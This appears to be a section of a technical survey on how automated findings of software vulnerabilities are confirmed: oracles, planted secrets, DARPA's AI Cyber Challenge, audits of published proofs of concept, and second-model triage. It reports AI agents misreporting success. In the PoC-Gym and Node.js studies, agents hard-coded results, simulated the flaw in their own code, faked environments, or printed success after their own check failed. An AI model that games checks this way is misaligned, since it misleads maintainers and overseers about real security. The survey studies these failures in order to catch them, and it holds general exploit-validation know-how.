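An oracle determines whether a run confirms a finding by checking a fixed condition, such as whether the program stopped with a memory error. The condition should be very unlikely to hold unless the flaw is real, and the model under test should have no control over the check. An oracle that checked for database changes would not have confirmed the false `dbQuery` report from Snyk's benchmark.

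Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *ULYSSES*, measured how often agents' claimed successes are real when there is no oracle to check them. Their system, Ulysses, tries to prove suspected flaws in web applications. On synthetic Python test pages, only 42% of its agents' claimed successes were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. The scanner warnings that the agents started from were right about half the time, so the agents' claims were less reliable than the warnings.

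The paper gives Ulysses a precision of 100% "by construction" when the oracle is switched on. This figure is a design goal rather than a measurement, because Ulysses then reports only what the oracle has accepted, and the paper counts every accepted proof as correct.

### Memory errors and crashes

A program that reserves 16 bytes for a name and then writes a 17th will often keep running without a visible error. AddressSanitizer, a detector that developers build into a test copy of the program, keeps a map of the memory that the program may use and checks it before each read or write. It stops the program at the 17th byte and reports the line responsible. It also blocks memory for a while after the program frees it, so that it can catch any later use of that memory, an error called use-after-free.

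AddressSanitizer doesn't detect arithmetic overflows or reads of uninitialized memory, though other detectors do. None of these detectors catches a missing permission check, because the program runs normally even when it serves a user who lacks permission.

The largest test of this kind of proof was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source C and Java projects with 63 planted vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets a system crash the software through its supplied test programs. According to the contestant lkmidas (2025), crashes included errors raised by AddressSanitizer and similar detectors for C, and by Jazzer for Java. Jazzer can raise errors for some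 flaws that would not normally crash a program, such as path traversal.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, explain the scoring. A proof earned up to two points and a working repair up to six, and both lost value as the deadline approached. Inaccurate submissions reduced a system's score for that project, by 6% if half of its submissions were accurate and by 13% if 40% were. Both examples fit a multiplier of

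$$1-(1-a)^4$$

where $a$ is the share of submissions that were accurate. This is a mild penalty, since a maintainer would hardly accept a tool that was wrong half the time. It still decided second place, because the company Theori lost 16 points to it and finished nine points behind its rival Trail of Bits.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, or 25 by Zhang and colleagues' count. The 86% applies only to flaws that can cause a crash, and many were easy to find. Ordinary fuzzers that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same projects found 34 of the 63. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzers missed, mostly thanks to language models.

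Some systems missed valid proofs because of how they checked them. One planted flaw, in a video decoder, was an arithmetic overflow that AddressSanitizer can't detect, and only Trail of Bits used the right detector. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran the proof once discarded it, although the organisers ran each proof 100 times by default.

DARPA's figure of $152 per competition task is the cost per successful submission of any kind, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The total was $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. At $152 each, that would be about 2,360 successful submissions, but DARPA counted only 72 distinct vulnerabilities, so many submissions must have concerned the same flaws. Dividing the total by 72 gives about $5,000 per vulnerability, though this includes seven teams doing much of the same work.

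### Planted markers in JavaScript packages

Flaws in web software often cause no crash, so testers plant something for a successful attack to disturb. Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, did this for packages that run on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. Their system, LLMVD.js, has a separate oracle for each of four types of flaw:

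- **Code injection:** a marker function that the researchers planted has run.
- **Path traversal:** the test has read and printed a prepared file, called a sentinel file.
- **Command injection:** a command has left a particular file behind. The system deletes this file before each attempt, so an earlier success can't count twice.
- **Prototype pollution**, in which an attacker changes properties that many objects in a program share: the changed property shows up on another object.

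On 517 packages with known vulnerabilities, the oracles accepted proofs for 490, and the researchers upheld 433 of those after reading them. On 260 newly published packages, the oracles accepted proofs for 84, and the researchers upheld only 36. The share of accepted proofs that the researchers upheld fell from 88% to 43%. For path traversal in the new packages, they upheld only 6 of 37 accepted proofs.

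A likely reason is that every package in the first set had a real flaw. The researchers chose the new packages by using a text search for risky-looking code, and many were probably safe. In most of the rejected cases, the agent had faked part of the environment or called internal code that an outsider can't reach. The researchers applied strict rules and think some of the rejected proofs may still point to real flaws.

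The model cost an average of about $0.09 per package. If that average applies to the new packages, the model cost roughly $0.64 for each upheld flaw in them. Human review would add about $47 per upheld flaw if each of the 84 proofs cost $20 to check, as in the previous section's example.

### Secrets that a model cannot guess

If a fixed marker is available to the model, the model may be able to reproduce it without using the flaw. A challenge–response oracle instead creates a new random secret for each test and accepts the proof only if the secret appears where a successful attack would put it. A guess at a 128-bit secret would be right about once in $3\times10^{38}$ attempts.

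Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, built such oracles around what an attacker gains rather than the type of mistake in the code:

| What the attacker gains | What the oracle checks |
|---|---|
| Reading files | The agent returns a secret stored in a file on the target |
| Writing files | A file that did not exist before now contains the secret |
| Running code | A prepared script on the target has run and written the secret to a file |
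| Making the server send requests | A listener has received the secret from the target, not from the agent |
| Getting past a login | The agent returns a secret available only by reaching a protected page without logging in |
| Denial of service | The target has crashed or stopped responding |

The last check uses no secret, but the agent still can't pass it just by claiming success. One oracle can cover many types of flaw, since injected commands and memory errors can both let an attacker run code. So people only have to review a few oracles and test environments instead of every finding.

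Antiproof first tries to prove in an isolated test that a suspected flaw breaks a security rule, then tries to prove on a realistic installation that an attacker could gain something from it. In 50 widely used projects, its rules flagged 17,574 places. It obtained 1,212 proofs of the first kind and 510 of the second, at a total cost of $2,828, or about $5.50 per proof of the second kind.

The share of flaws that passed the second test varied widely between programs. In vLLM, a program for running language models, 49 of 56 passed, but in the operating system FreeBSD only 3 of 180 did. A real bug can still be of little use to an attacker, for example if it exposes a single byte of memory. FreeBSD's low figure could also mean that the agent was poor at attacking operating systems.

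Antiproof detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities in two public test sets, but its precision on new ones is unknown. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and have received 12 CVEs so far, but they don't report how many of the 510 accepted proofs were wrong.

Ulysses uses similar planted secrets and runs the agent on a separate machine from the application and its oracle. Only the application can reach the listeners that wait for stolen data or a remote connection, so the agent can't fake a successful attack by contacting them directly. However, the oracle doesn't identify which flaw produced an effect, so when the researchers tested for a particular CVE, they also checked that the successful request matched it.

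Ulysses tried to prove a known vulnerability in each of 25 real web applications. It succeeded on 10 when given public information about the flaw and the affected component, and on 4 when it had to find the flaw itself. All 25 vulnerabilities were real, so the missing proofs were failures of the system. Ulysses tried each application only once under each condition, and more attempts might well have produced more proofs. The paper gives time limits, such as 300 seconds for each synthetic test page, but no dollar costs.

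### BugStone-E2E: 2,933 findings, 644 with runtime evidence

BugStone-E2E, the IBM system whose findings changed over ten identical scans, normally follows its scan with a validation stage. An agent builds the project in an isolated environment and adds memory-error detectors where they apply. Another agent takes one finding at a time, tries to reach the reported operation and watches for an effect that fits the type of flaw. After each test, the system saves the evidence and restores the environment so one test can't affect the next.

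Across 14 projects, the scans produced 2,933 findings after the removal of duplicates. *The History Is the Detector* reports what happened to them:

| Outcome | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime evidence, such as a crash, a detector's report or another signal at the suspected operation | 644 | 22% |
| Rejected as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 | 37% |
| An argument that an attacker could reach the code, but no effect | 382 | 13% |
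| Not yet run | 808 | 28% |

BugStone has separate labels for findings that are "not exploitable" and findings that "could not be tested". A finding might be untestable because the project would not build or needed special equipment. Many tools would discard both kinds. Most of the 808 findings whose tests have not yet run are waiting for computing time, and 704 of them are in FreeBSD.

A finding that lacks runtime evidence may still be real. If all 644 confirmed findings are real and all 1,099 rejections are correct, then between 30% and 48% of the 2,125 findings that went through validation are real, depending on the 382 that were neither confirmed nor rejected. Including the 808 findings that have not gone through validation widens the range to between 22% and 63%. That range may still be too narrow, because the validation agents reread the findings before testing them, so some rejections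 may rest on a model's judgement.

A made-up example shows how much a failed test should count. Suppose 200 of 1,000 findings are real, and a test confirms 60% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones:

| | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 8 | 94% |
| Not confirmed | 80 | 792 | 9% |

Confirmation raises the chance that a finding is real from 20% to 94%, while a failed test lowers it only to 9%. Deleting every unconfirmed finding would discard 80 real flaws. If the test could confirm only 10% of real flaws, a failed test would barely change the chance that a finding is real.

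Runtime evidence also varies in strength. Of the 644 findings with runtime evidence, 224 had a working proof of concept, and 62 met BugStone's strictest standard for a confirmed exploit. All 95 in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, had a working proof of concept, compared with 40 of 459 in the FreeBSD operating system. The 644 therefore include many cases in which the program misbehaved during a run but BugStone had not shown that an attacker could cause the misbehavior.

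Validation can't recover flaws that the scan missed. On an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, BugStone's scan found 33 of 64 vulnerabilities that later became public, while OpenAI's Codex scanner found 22. The paper doesn't give the cost of validation, but the model's review of one project, Pillow, cost about $161 per run before that stage.

### Testing the repair in both directions

For findings with a working proof, BugStone can also write a patch and run the same proof with and without it. The proof must work on the original program, fail after the patch is applied, and work again when BugStone removes the patch. The last step matters because a proof can also fail if the patch broke the build or a server stopped running.

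| Original program | With the repair | Repair removed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof works | Proof fails | Proof works | The repair blocks this proof |
| Proof works | Proof works | Not needed | The repair does not block it |
| Proof works | Proof fails | Proof fails | Something else has changed, so the test is void |

The test also supports the original finding because it links the effect to the code that the patch changed. BugStone wrote patches for 23 findings, and all passed. The median patch changed eight lines.

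This test is small and rather easy. Only 11 of the findings came from an independent project, OpenAI's Python library, and the rest from two practice programs. The agent copied the results into its report, and the researchers did not rerun the test. The paper's count for the 14 projects also shows no runtime evidence for any finding in that library. This discrepancy is unexplained, but the patch test may have used a separate scan.

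A patch can be wrong even if the proof of the vulnerability fails with it and works without it. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents, both running an older Claude model, working proofs of the contest's vulnerabilities. The agents produced 110 patches that compiled, stopped the proof and passed the project's own tests. Two reviewers read the patches and found 46 (42%) wrong. Some limited an endless loop without fixing its cause, and one changed the colours at the edges of an image. All 46 would almost certainly have passed BugStone's test, since removing them would bring back the original flaw.

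The contest systems also varied widely in patch accuracy. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct, compared with 32% of Theori's. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several proofs, run a fuzzer on the repaired program or have a model review the change.

### Flaws that leave no signal

Permission errors are hard to test because the oracle must specify who is allowed to do what. Suppose a payroll site lets any employee open a colleague's payslip. The server returns an ordinary page and nothing crashes. A tester could plant a secret in one employee's payslip and check whether another employee can read it, but this confirms an error only if someone has decided that such access should be forbidden. If managers may read their team's payslips, a manager's access to the secret could be correct behaviour.

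Design errors can be even harder to confirm by running the program. One of the wolfSSL vulnerabilities involved reusing a nonce, a number meant to be used once, for more than one message. None of the scanners compared in BugStone's study found it. Reusing a nonce can badly weaken the encryption, but the program still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, so a memory-error detector reports nothing. An oracle would need a rule against reusing nonces and a record of those already used.

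To cover such cases, Antiproof adds assertions, which are checks that crash the program when it breaks a stated rule. This extends runtime testing well beyond memory errors, but if a model generates a rule that misstates what the software should allow, the assertion can make correct behaviour look like a flaw.

Neither Antiproof nor Ulysses covers cross-site scripting, where the harm occurs in a visitor's browser instead of on the server. Cross-site scripting was the main type of flaw that BugStone reported in WordPress, and none of its 18 findings there had runtime evidence. Ulysses also has no oracle for denial of service or memory errors. Some software is hard to run in a test environment, for example because it needs particular hardware or another company's login service.

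The AI Cyber Challenge also tested whether systems could tell true reports from false ones, using eight true reports and five false ones. Trail of Bits' system accepted a report only if it had a matching proof, and it judged only one report, which it got right. Team Atlanta's system used the same approach and judged eight, but wrongly matched proofs to two of the false reports. Neither system could reject a false report, because a crash cannot show that a flaw is absent. Team 42-b3yond-6ug's system relied mainly on a language model's judgement and got 10 of the 13 right.

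## When does a successful test fail to prove the vulnerability?

A successful test doesn't prove a vulnerability if something else caused the effect, or if the test relied on conditions that no attacker could create. A crash may come from a mistake in the test, and a test may print a success message regardless of what the program does. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, reran published proofs of concept for known CVEs and compared the results of 30 of them on vulnerable and fixed versions of the software. In 20, the supposed sign of the vulnerability also appeared on the fixed version.

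### A ladder of evidence

Chen grades each proof by four conditions. The table shows how they apply to CVE-2025-30223, a cross-site scripting flaw in the web framework Beego, whose proof met all four.

| Condition | Requirement | Result for Beego |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The test produces a crash, a message or another sign of success | The test reported success |
| Expected behaviour | The signal fits the flaw that the CVE describes | The page returned the attacker's script unchanged |
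| Negative control | Harmless input produces no signal | No signal |
| Patched counterfactual | The same attack produces no signal on the repaired version | Version 2.3.6 turned the script into harmless text |

Chen wrote down the expected behaviour for every CVE before running the tests, so that an alarming result could not change the standard. The negative control rules out a signal that appears regardless of the input, and the patched counterfactual rules out one that appears regardless of whether the software is patched. A proof can pass either check and fail the other, so strict confirmation requires both.

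### 102 published tests, run again

The tests came from a 2025 benchmark by Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, who used language models to reproduce known CVEs. They had marked 71 of its 102 cases as successes and 31 as failures. Some problems were visible before any test ran. In 58 cases, the script named a different CVE from the one declared. Sometimes the script also tested the wrong vulnerability. The test declared for CVE-2023-25668, a flaw in TensorFlow, exercised CVE-2023-25676 instead.

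The main set of 87 runs produced 34 signals. Chen then put as many as possible through the other checks, along with four signals from a pilot run:

| Check | Signals with a clear result | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fits the flaw's expected behaviour | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| No signal on harmless input | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| No signal on the repaired version | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Chen attempted 19 negative controls, but three gave no usable result. Only two of the 102 proofs passed every check. The other 100 are not necessarily false, because many never produced a signal in the new environment or did not go through all the checks.

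A clean result on the repaired version did not prove the vulnerability either. Of the ten signals that disappeared in that version, five did not match the flaw the CVE describes, and two others also appeared on harmless input. New releases often fix several flaws at once, so a test aimed at the wrong flaw can stop working after an update.

Most of the tests came with their own oracle, which printed a message when it judged that the attack had worked. Chen compared these messages with the results on the repaired versions:

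| | Signal disappeared on the repaired version | Signal persisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Test reported success** | 6 | 11 |
| **Test did not report success** | 4 | 9 |

If a signal that disappeared counts as genuine, the oracles reported success for 6 of the 10 genuine signals (60% sensitivity) and correctly gave no success message for 9 of the 20 others (45% specificity). Signals were genuine about as often with a success message (6 of 17, or 35%) as without one (4 of 13, or 31%), so the messages were almost useless as evidence. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could lie anywhere from 31% to 83% and the specificity from 26% to 66%.

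### The OpenSSL crash

A proof can look convincing and still miss the flaw, as happened with CVE-2020-1967. The real vulnerability is in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A malformed message sent while setting up an encrypted connection could crash the receiving program.

The published test called an OpenSSL function directly instead of sending such a message, and it passed the function a null pointer in place of valid data. The test included the comment "simulate vulnerability". The program crashed, as Chen's expected behaviour for this CVE required. But the test also crashed version 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix, because the function can't handle that null pointer in any version.

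Other tests counted ordinary behaviour as a successful attack. A test for a flaw in the Rust programming language counted a deliberate program stop as success, so it reported the flaw in both the vulnerable and repaired versions. A test for Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, missed a successful attack because its oracle checked for a file that the attack never created.

### How far does the audit reach?

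Chen is the study's only author and calls the results exploratory. All the cases come from one benchmark, so the failure rates may not apply to other collections of proofs.

Some of the "repaired" versions may also have lacked the repair. Chen built several by upgrading packages on old operating systems, whose package sources no longer supplied the fix. A real exploit would still work on such a build, and the audit would count it as a false signal. Three of the 20 persisting signals matched the expected behaviour and disappeared on harmless input, as they would if the flaw was real and the repair was missing. The 45% specificity depends on the same builds. However, missing repairs can't explain cases like OpenSSL, where the comparison used the official fix.

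*PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2025) found a lower but still substantial failure rate. The researchers had an agent write proofs for 23 real flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The agent produced 50 proofs that ran. The researchers checked these using the developers' own patches and found that 32 were correct, so about a third of them did not demonstrate the flaw.

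### Proofs that never reach the flaw

Running a proof on the repaired version shows that something is wrong with the proof, but doesn't identify the problem. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) recorded which lines of code each proof executed and compared them with the known location of the flaw. The study used 20 Java CVEs and three agent-model combinations: Claude Code with Sonnet 4, Codex with GPT-5, and Codex with the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

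A proof looked valid at runtime if it finished without an error and printed a success marker. In some runs, the agent also received a suggested path through the code, and the proof had to reach the end of that path.

| Setting | Runs | Looked valid at runtime | Reached the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggested path | 60 | 52 | 22 |
| Suggested path | 278 | 64 | 43 |
| **All** | **338** | **116** | **65** |

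Of the 116 proofs that looked valid, 51 (44%) never reached the vulnerable code. The other 65 covered 12 of the 20 CVEs. The share of false successes fell from 58% to 33% when the proof had to follow a path, although the agents' prompts also differed between the two settings.

One recurring error was hard-coding the result. For a flaw in Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting Java services, an agent wrote its own component that returned fixed values and ran the "injected" code itself, so the test did not involve Dubbo's vulnerable code. Another proof for the same flaw printed a success message even after its own check had failed, although the prompt included an instruction not to report success blindly.

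Agents also simulated the vulnerability inside the test. The library plexus-archiver had a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. An agent wrote its own unpacking routine with the same flaw and attacked that instead of calling the library. The files did end up outside the folder, so an oracle that checked only for the files would have accepted the proof.

A proof that reaches the vulnerable code may still not exploit it, because harmless calls can run the same function. Some of the 65 proofs may therefore also be false. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make these mistakes less often, but someone still has to check what each proof executed.

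### When the target gives misleading answers

An agent that attacks a running system learns about it mostly from the system's replies, which defenders sometimes falsify to waste an attacker's time. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how false replies affect five models attacking a practice web shop with three real flaws. In half of the 450 runs, a program between the agent and the shop altered some replies while leaving the flaws in place. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of the flaw, reported the flaw and supported the report with that evidence.

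| Flaw | Success with normal replies | Success with misleading replies |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 44% | 0% |
| Password hash exposed in a login token | 84% | 59% |
| Access to another customer's basket | 45% | 40% |

With misleading replies, agents looking for the SQL injection took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching normal runs, but none recovered valid evidence. Doubling the time limit in a smaller experiment did not help. The program altered every relevant reply in the SQL injection runs but only the first one or two for the other flaws, so SQL injection isn't necessarily the easiest flaw to hide.

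These results measure missed flaws, not false findings. They are another reason not to treat an agent's failure as evidence that software is safe. They also suggest that an oracle should check the target's files or database directly where possible, because an oracle that relies on replies can miss real flaws and could presumably also confirm false ones.

### Could an attacker get there?

A proof can run the right code but start from a position that no attacker would have. This is common when researchers fuzz a library, because a library doesn't run by itself and needs a small program, called a driver, to call its functions. If the driver passes the wrong size for a piece of memory, the library may crash even though the mistake is in the driver.

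*FuzzAgent* (2026) compares four systems that use language models to write drivers for C and C++ libraries. After automatic filtering, between 94% and nearly 100% of the crashes that the three earlier systems attributed to the libraries were false, compared with 20% (26 of 128) for FuzzAgent, the paper's own system. Twelve of those 26 false crashes occurred because the agent had not found the library's documented rules for using a function. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), another system's drivers produced 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes with similar causes.

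A crash found by calling an internal function directly may be impossible in practice if every public function checks the input first. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that fuzz drivers use a library's public functions and start from places attackers could plausibly reach.

Even a real bug in a library may be out of an attacker's reach. FuzzAgent found 21 bugs in libaom, which encodes and decodes video. Seven could be triggered through libaom's own command-line programs, using a specially made file or unusual command-line options. The difference matters because people often open video files from strangers, while someone who can choose the options may already control the computer. The other 14 bugs may be reachable through other programs that use libaom, so whether an attacker can reach them can differ between installations.

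Maintainers sometimes reject a proof because the behaviour it demonstrates is intended. FuzzAgent reported that the video library libvpx could run out of memory on a very large image. The maintainers replied that the format allows images of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, so a program that opens one has to be prepared to run out of memory. The agent could not have learned this from the documentation available to it.

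Triggering a bug with realistic input doesn't show that the bug matters, either. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models look for ordinary bugs in 20 projects. At most 8% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Yet model judges, who had to demonstrate each bug with input that a real user might supply, confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings. Maintainers may not have noticed many of these bugs, since the researchers estimate that even a perfect tool would score only 26% to 47% on the matching measure.

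### What can replace the official patch?

A newly discovered flaw has no official patch, so testers can't make the comparison that exposed the OpenSSL test. They can write a trial patch, try harmless input or ask someone else to reproduce the result. Each of these catches different mistakes:

| Why the proof is false | Trial patch | Harmless input | Rerun by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test simulates the flaw in its own code | Catches it | May miss it | Misses it |
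| The test prints success regardless | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| The test passes an argument that no attacker could supply | May miss it | May miss it | Misses it |
| The effect depends on the tester's unusual setup | May miss it | May miss it | Catches it |

Testing a proof with and without a trial patch, as in BugStone, can show that the effect depends on the project's code, but not that the code was vulnerable. In the OpenSSL test, a patch that made the function reject null pointers would stop the crash, and removing the patch would bring it back, so the false proof would pass. An official patch is better evidence because its developers wrote it to fix a flaw they understood, while a tester usually writes a trial patch to stop one particular proof.

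*P2Patch* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. After each patch, an agent looks for another way to exploit the same flaw, and later patches must block every way it has found. This helps show whether a patch repairs the cause or only blocks one input. But if the agent finds no way around the patch, it may have missed one, and the procedure assumes that the original flaw was real.

Negative controls, which repeat the test with a harmless input, take little effort and need no patch. In Chen's audit, 7 of the 16 clear results failed this check. The harmless input should resemble the attack as closely as possible. Even then, a negative control would probably not have caught the OpenSSL mistake, because the function should work normally on valid data.

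Rerunning a test on another computer is the weakest check in the table, since the OpenSSL test would crash on any computer. Reproduction works better when the second person also examines how the test uses the software. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 reports of bugs found by AI-assisted fuzzing. Before sending them, the submitters reran each proof on the latest version, and other reviewers checked whether the driver had misused the library. Maintainers reached a clear decision on 39 reports and accepted 37. They rejected one because the failure appeared only with error detectors switched on, and the other because they did not think the problem was worth fixing.

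In the most demanding form of reproduction, the second tester receives the claim but not the proof, and must attack through a public entry point. To reproduce the OpenSSL flaw this way, the tester would have to send the malformed message over a connection, and a null pointer would not help. A failed attempt would not refute the claim, for the reasons in the previous section, but a successful one would be much stronger evidence than rerunning the same script.

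Testers can also decide in advance what an attacker must not be able to do. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, wrote 495 such checks for 13 Android apps. One app, Home Assistant, can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. The researchers installed an attacking app with only ordinary permissions, ran it, and then read the location from the server. The location had changed, revealing a new vulnerability, now CVE-2026-54318.

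This approach needs no patch, and it deals with reachability by setting the attacker's privileges before the test starts, but it depends on people writing the rules correctly. As a negative control, the researchers ran an attack that did nothing, and no check reported a problem. This shows that the checks don't report a problem every time, but they might still mistake legitimate use for an attack. The project found 23 new vulnerabilities, and maintainers had confirmed 12 of them when the paper appeared.

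The comparison with a patched version can also be made later. MobileCybench saved each successful attack and later replayed it on pairs of app versions, with and without the patch for a particular vulnerability. This linked the attacks to 19 separate vulnerabilities without running the agents again. Anyone who reports a new flaw can save the attack that demonstrates it and replay it on both versions once an official patch exists.

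## Can a second model or a human reviewer do the checking?

A second model can remove most of a scanner's false alarms, but it also discards real flaws, including most flaws of certain types. Human reviewers usually make the final decision, taking from about 25 minutes to eight hours per finding. This kind of review is often the only check available, because many findings never get a convincing, runnable proof.

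A model doing triage is given a finding and the code, then accepts or rejects the finding. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java test programs. The program stores a visitor's text in a lookup table under one key, retrieves a harmless fixed value from another key, and uses that value in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both report command injection because they don't track which value is stored under which key. A reviewer who compares the two keys can reject the finding.

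### 314 real flaws dismissed

The benchmark has 1,415 vulnerable programs and 1,325 safe ones. Four static analysers together flagged 1,303 of the safe programs. Xiong and Zhang had three models review these findings, either with a single prompt or in one of three agent harnesses. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in a harness called SWE-agent, reduced the share of safe programs flagged from 98% to 6.3%. With a single prompt, the same model left 23% flagged.

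The agent's main advantage was that it could open other files. In one program, a filename seemed to come from the visitor, but the function that supplied it, which was in a separate file, always returned "bar". The agent read that function and rejected the finding, while the model with a single prompt wrongly confirmed path traversal.

The same agent then reviewed the vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314 (22%). The losses varied enormously by type:

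| Type of flaw | Vulnerable programs | Wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection (altering a directory or XML query) | 42 | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 246 | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 272 | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 126 | 2.4% |
| Cookie not restricted to encrypted connections | 36 | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation (storing untrusted data among trusted data) | 83 | 77% |
| Weak cryptography | 130 | 77% |
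| Weak hashing | 129 | 85% |

These rates imply that the last four types account for about 289 of the 314 lost flaws. Among the other programs, the loss was only about 2.4%.

A reviewer can settle most injection findings by following data from source to sink, but judging a hashing algorithm requires knowing which algorithms are weak and what the program uses the hash for. The agent sometimes dismissed findings about weak hashes as advice about good practice. That could be the right decision in a real project where nothing important depends on the hash, but the benchmark counts it as a missed flaw.

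Because the test programs are synthetic and each contains at most one planted flaw, Xiong and Zhang also tested the reviewers on two samples of 50 CodeQL findings from real projects. The table shows four of the results. Some totals differ, apparently because not every run finished.

| Code | Reviewer | False findings removed | Real findings dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | GPT-5 in OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
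| Java | Claude Sonnet 4 in Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Java | DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| C and C++ | Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

The paper's abstract highlights that the GPT-5 reviewer identified "up to 93.3%" of false positives, but that reviewer also dismissed two thirds of the real findings. Rejecting every finding would have scored 100% on that measure. The C and C++ result is much better, though the task was fairly easy because at least 12 of the 22 false findings wrongly called a variable unused, which the agent could refute by searching for a later use.

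Agents can also flag code for problems other than the one they are supposed to check. DeepSeek correctly cleared 145 safe programs when given a single prompt but flagged them when it ran in SWE-agent, often citing other concerns, such as error messages that visitors could see. A reviewer that looks for anything wrong with the code will usually find something, even if the original finding is false.

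### One verdict for a whole group

Scanners often group similar findings to shorten the report. If a group contains five real findings and two false ones, a reviewer who gives one verdict for the whole group must either accept the two false findings or reject the five real ones.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, measured this effect with Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that tests running web applications. On two practice applications, Burp Suite produced 70 real findings and 21 false ones, in about 30 groups. All the false findings were in five groups that also contained real ones. When models gave one verdict per group, the best of the six tested removed 9 of the 21 false findings but also 25 of the 70 real ones. When one of the models, GLM-4, judged each finding separately, it removed 10 false findings and 22 real ones. A more detailed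 prompt reduced the number of real findings lost to 16.

In principle, judging findings separately can't be worse than judging them as a group, because a reviewer can still give every finding in a group the same verdict. But the measured gain was only one more false finding removed. Because there were only 21 false findings, the 95% interval for the share removed is wide, from 19% to 76%.

SQL injection, which caused few losses in *Sifting the Noise*, was the worst type here. GLM-4 with the detailed prompt removed 10 of 12 false SQL injection findings but also dismissed 13 of 18 real ones. It was given only the server's responses, while Xiong and Zhang's agents could read the source code. A database error can follow either a successful injection or harmless text that happens to contain SQL, so the response alone often doesn't show which one occurred.

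### Judging whether a test showed the flaw

A model can also review the result of a test. Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, present PoVSmith, which uses OpenAI's Codex to write tests for Java applications that depend on vulnerable libraries. Each test is supposed to show that an attacker could exploit the library's flaw through the application. GPT-5.1 then reads the test and the log of its execution and decides whether it worked. The researchers checked all 152 tests by hand:

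| | GPT-5.1 said it worked | GPT-5.1 said it failed or was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Test showed the flaw** | 69 | 15 |
| **Test did not show the flaw** | 34 | 34 |

GPT-5.1 judged 103 of the 152 tests correctly (68%), compared with the 55% it would have got right by approving every test. It approved half of the tests that did not show the flaw. It described its confidence as "high" every time, so its stated confidence did not help identify doubtful verdicts.

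One unsuccessful test checked the version number of the Fastjson library and raised an error labeling that version vulnerable. The error appeared in the log even though no attack had taken place.

Codex's own verdicts on its tests were right 62% of the time. Kanchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 did slightly better because it read logs from a separate run, whereas Codex relied on its own results.

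### When both models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose the second model normally accepts 20% of false findings, so it should reduce 100 of them to 20. If 50 of them rest on a misreading that both models share, it will accept those 50 and about ten of the others, leaving 60.

Models from the same family probably misread code in many of the same ways because their training is similar. Every Claude run in Snyk's benchmark reported the impossible `dbQuery` injection, so another Claude model might well have confirmed it. A reviewer that reads the first model's argument may also adopt its assumptions. In the earlier experiments, "VULNERABLE" labels and false notes from static analysers could change a model's verdict.

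Xiong and Zhang's results allow a rough check for shared errors. They examined 59 safe programs that both SWE-agent and OpenHands failed to clear. If both harnesses ran the same model and their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of shared failures would be only about 12 to 30, depending on the model. Some of the overlap probably comes from programs that are hard for any model, and a reviewer from another company might fail on those too.

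PoVSmith offers a more direct but very small comparison. GPT-5.1 judged 33 tests from each of three agents, and was correct on 24 from OpenAI's Codex, 26 from Google's Gemini and 24 from Mistral's agent. These results give no clear sign that GPT-5.1 was worse at judging work from its own family. But it read only the tests and logs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reviewer reads another model's argument.

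Tools from different makers can also make the same mistakes. At least 710 of the 1,303 false alarms in *Sifting the Noise* were reported by all three of CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube, so a vote among those tools would have kept them.

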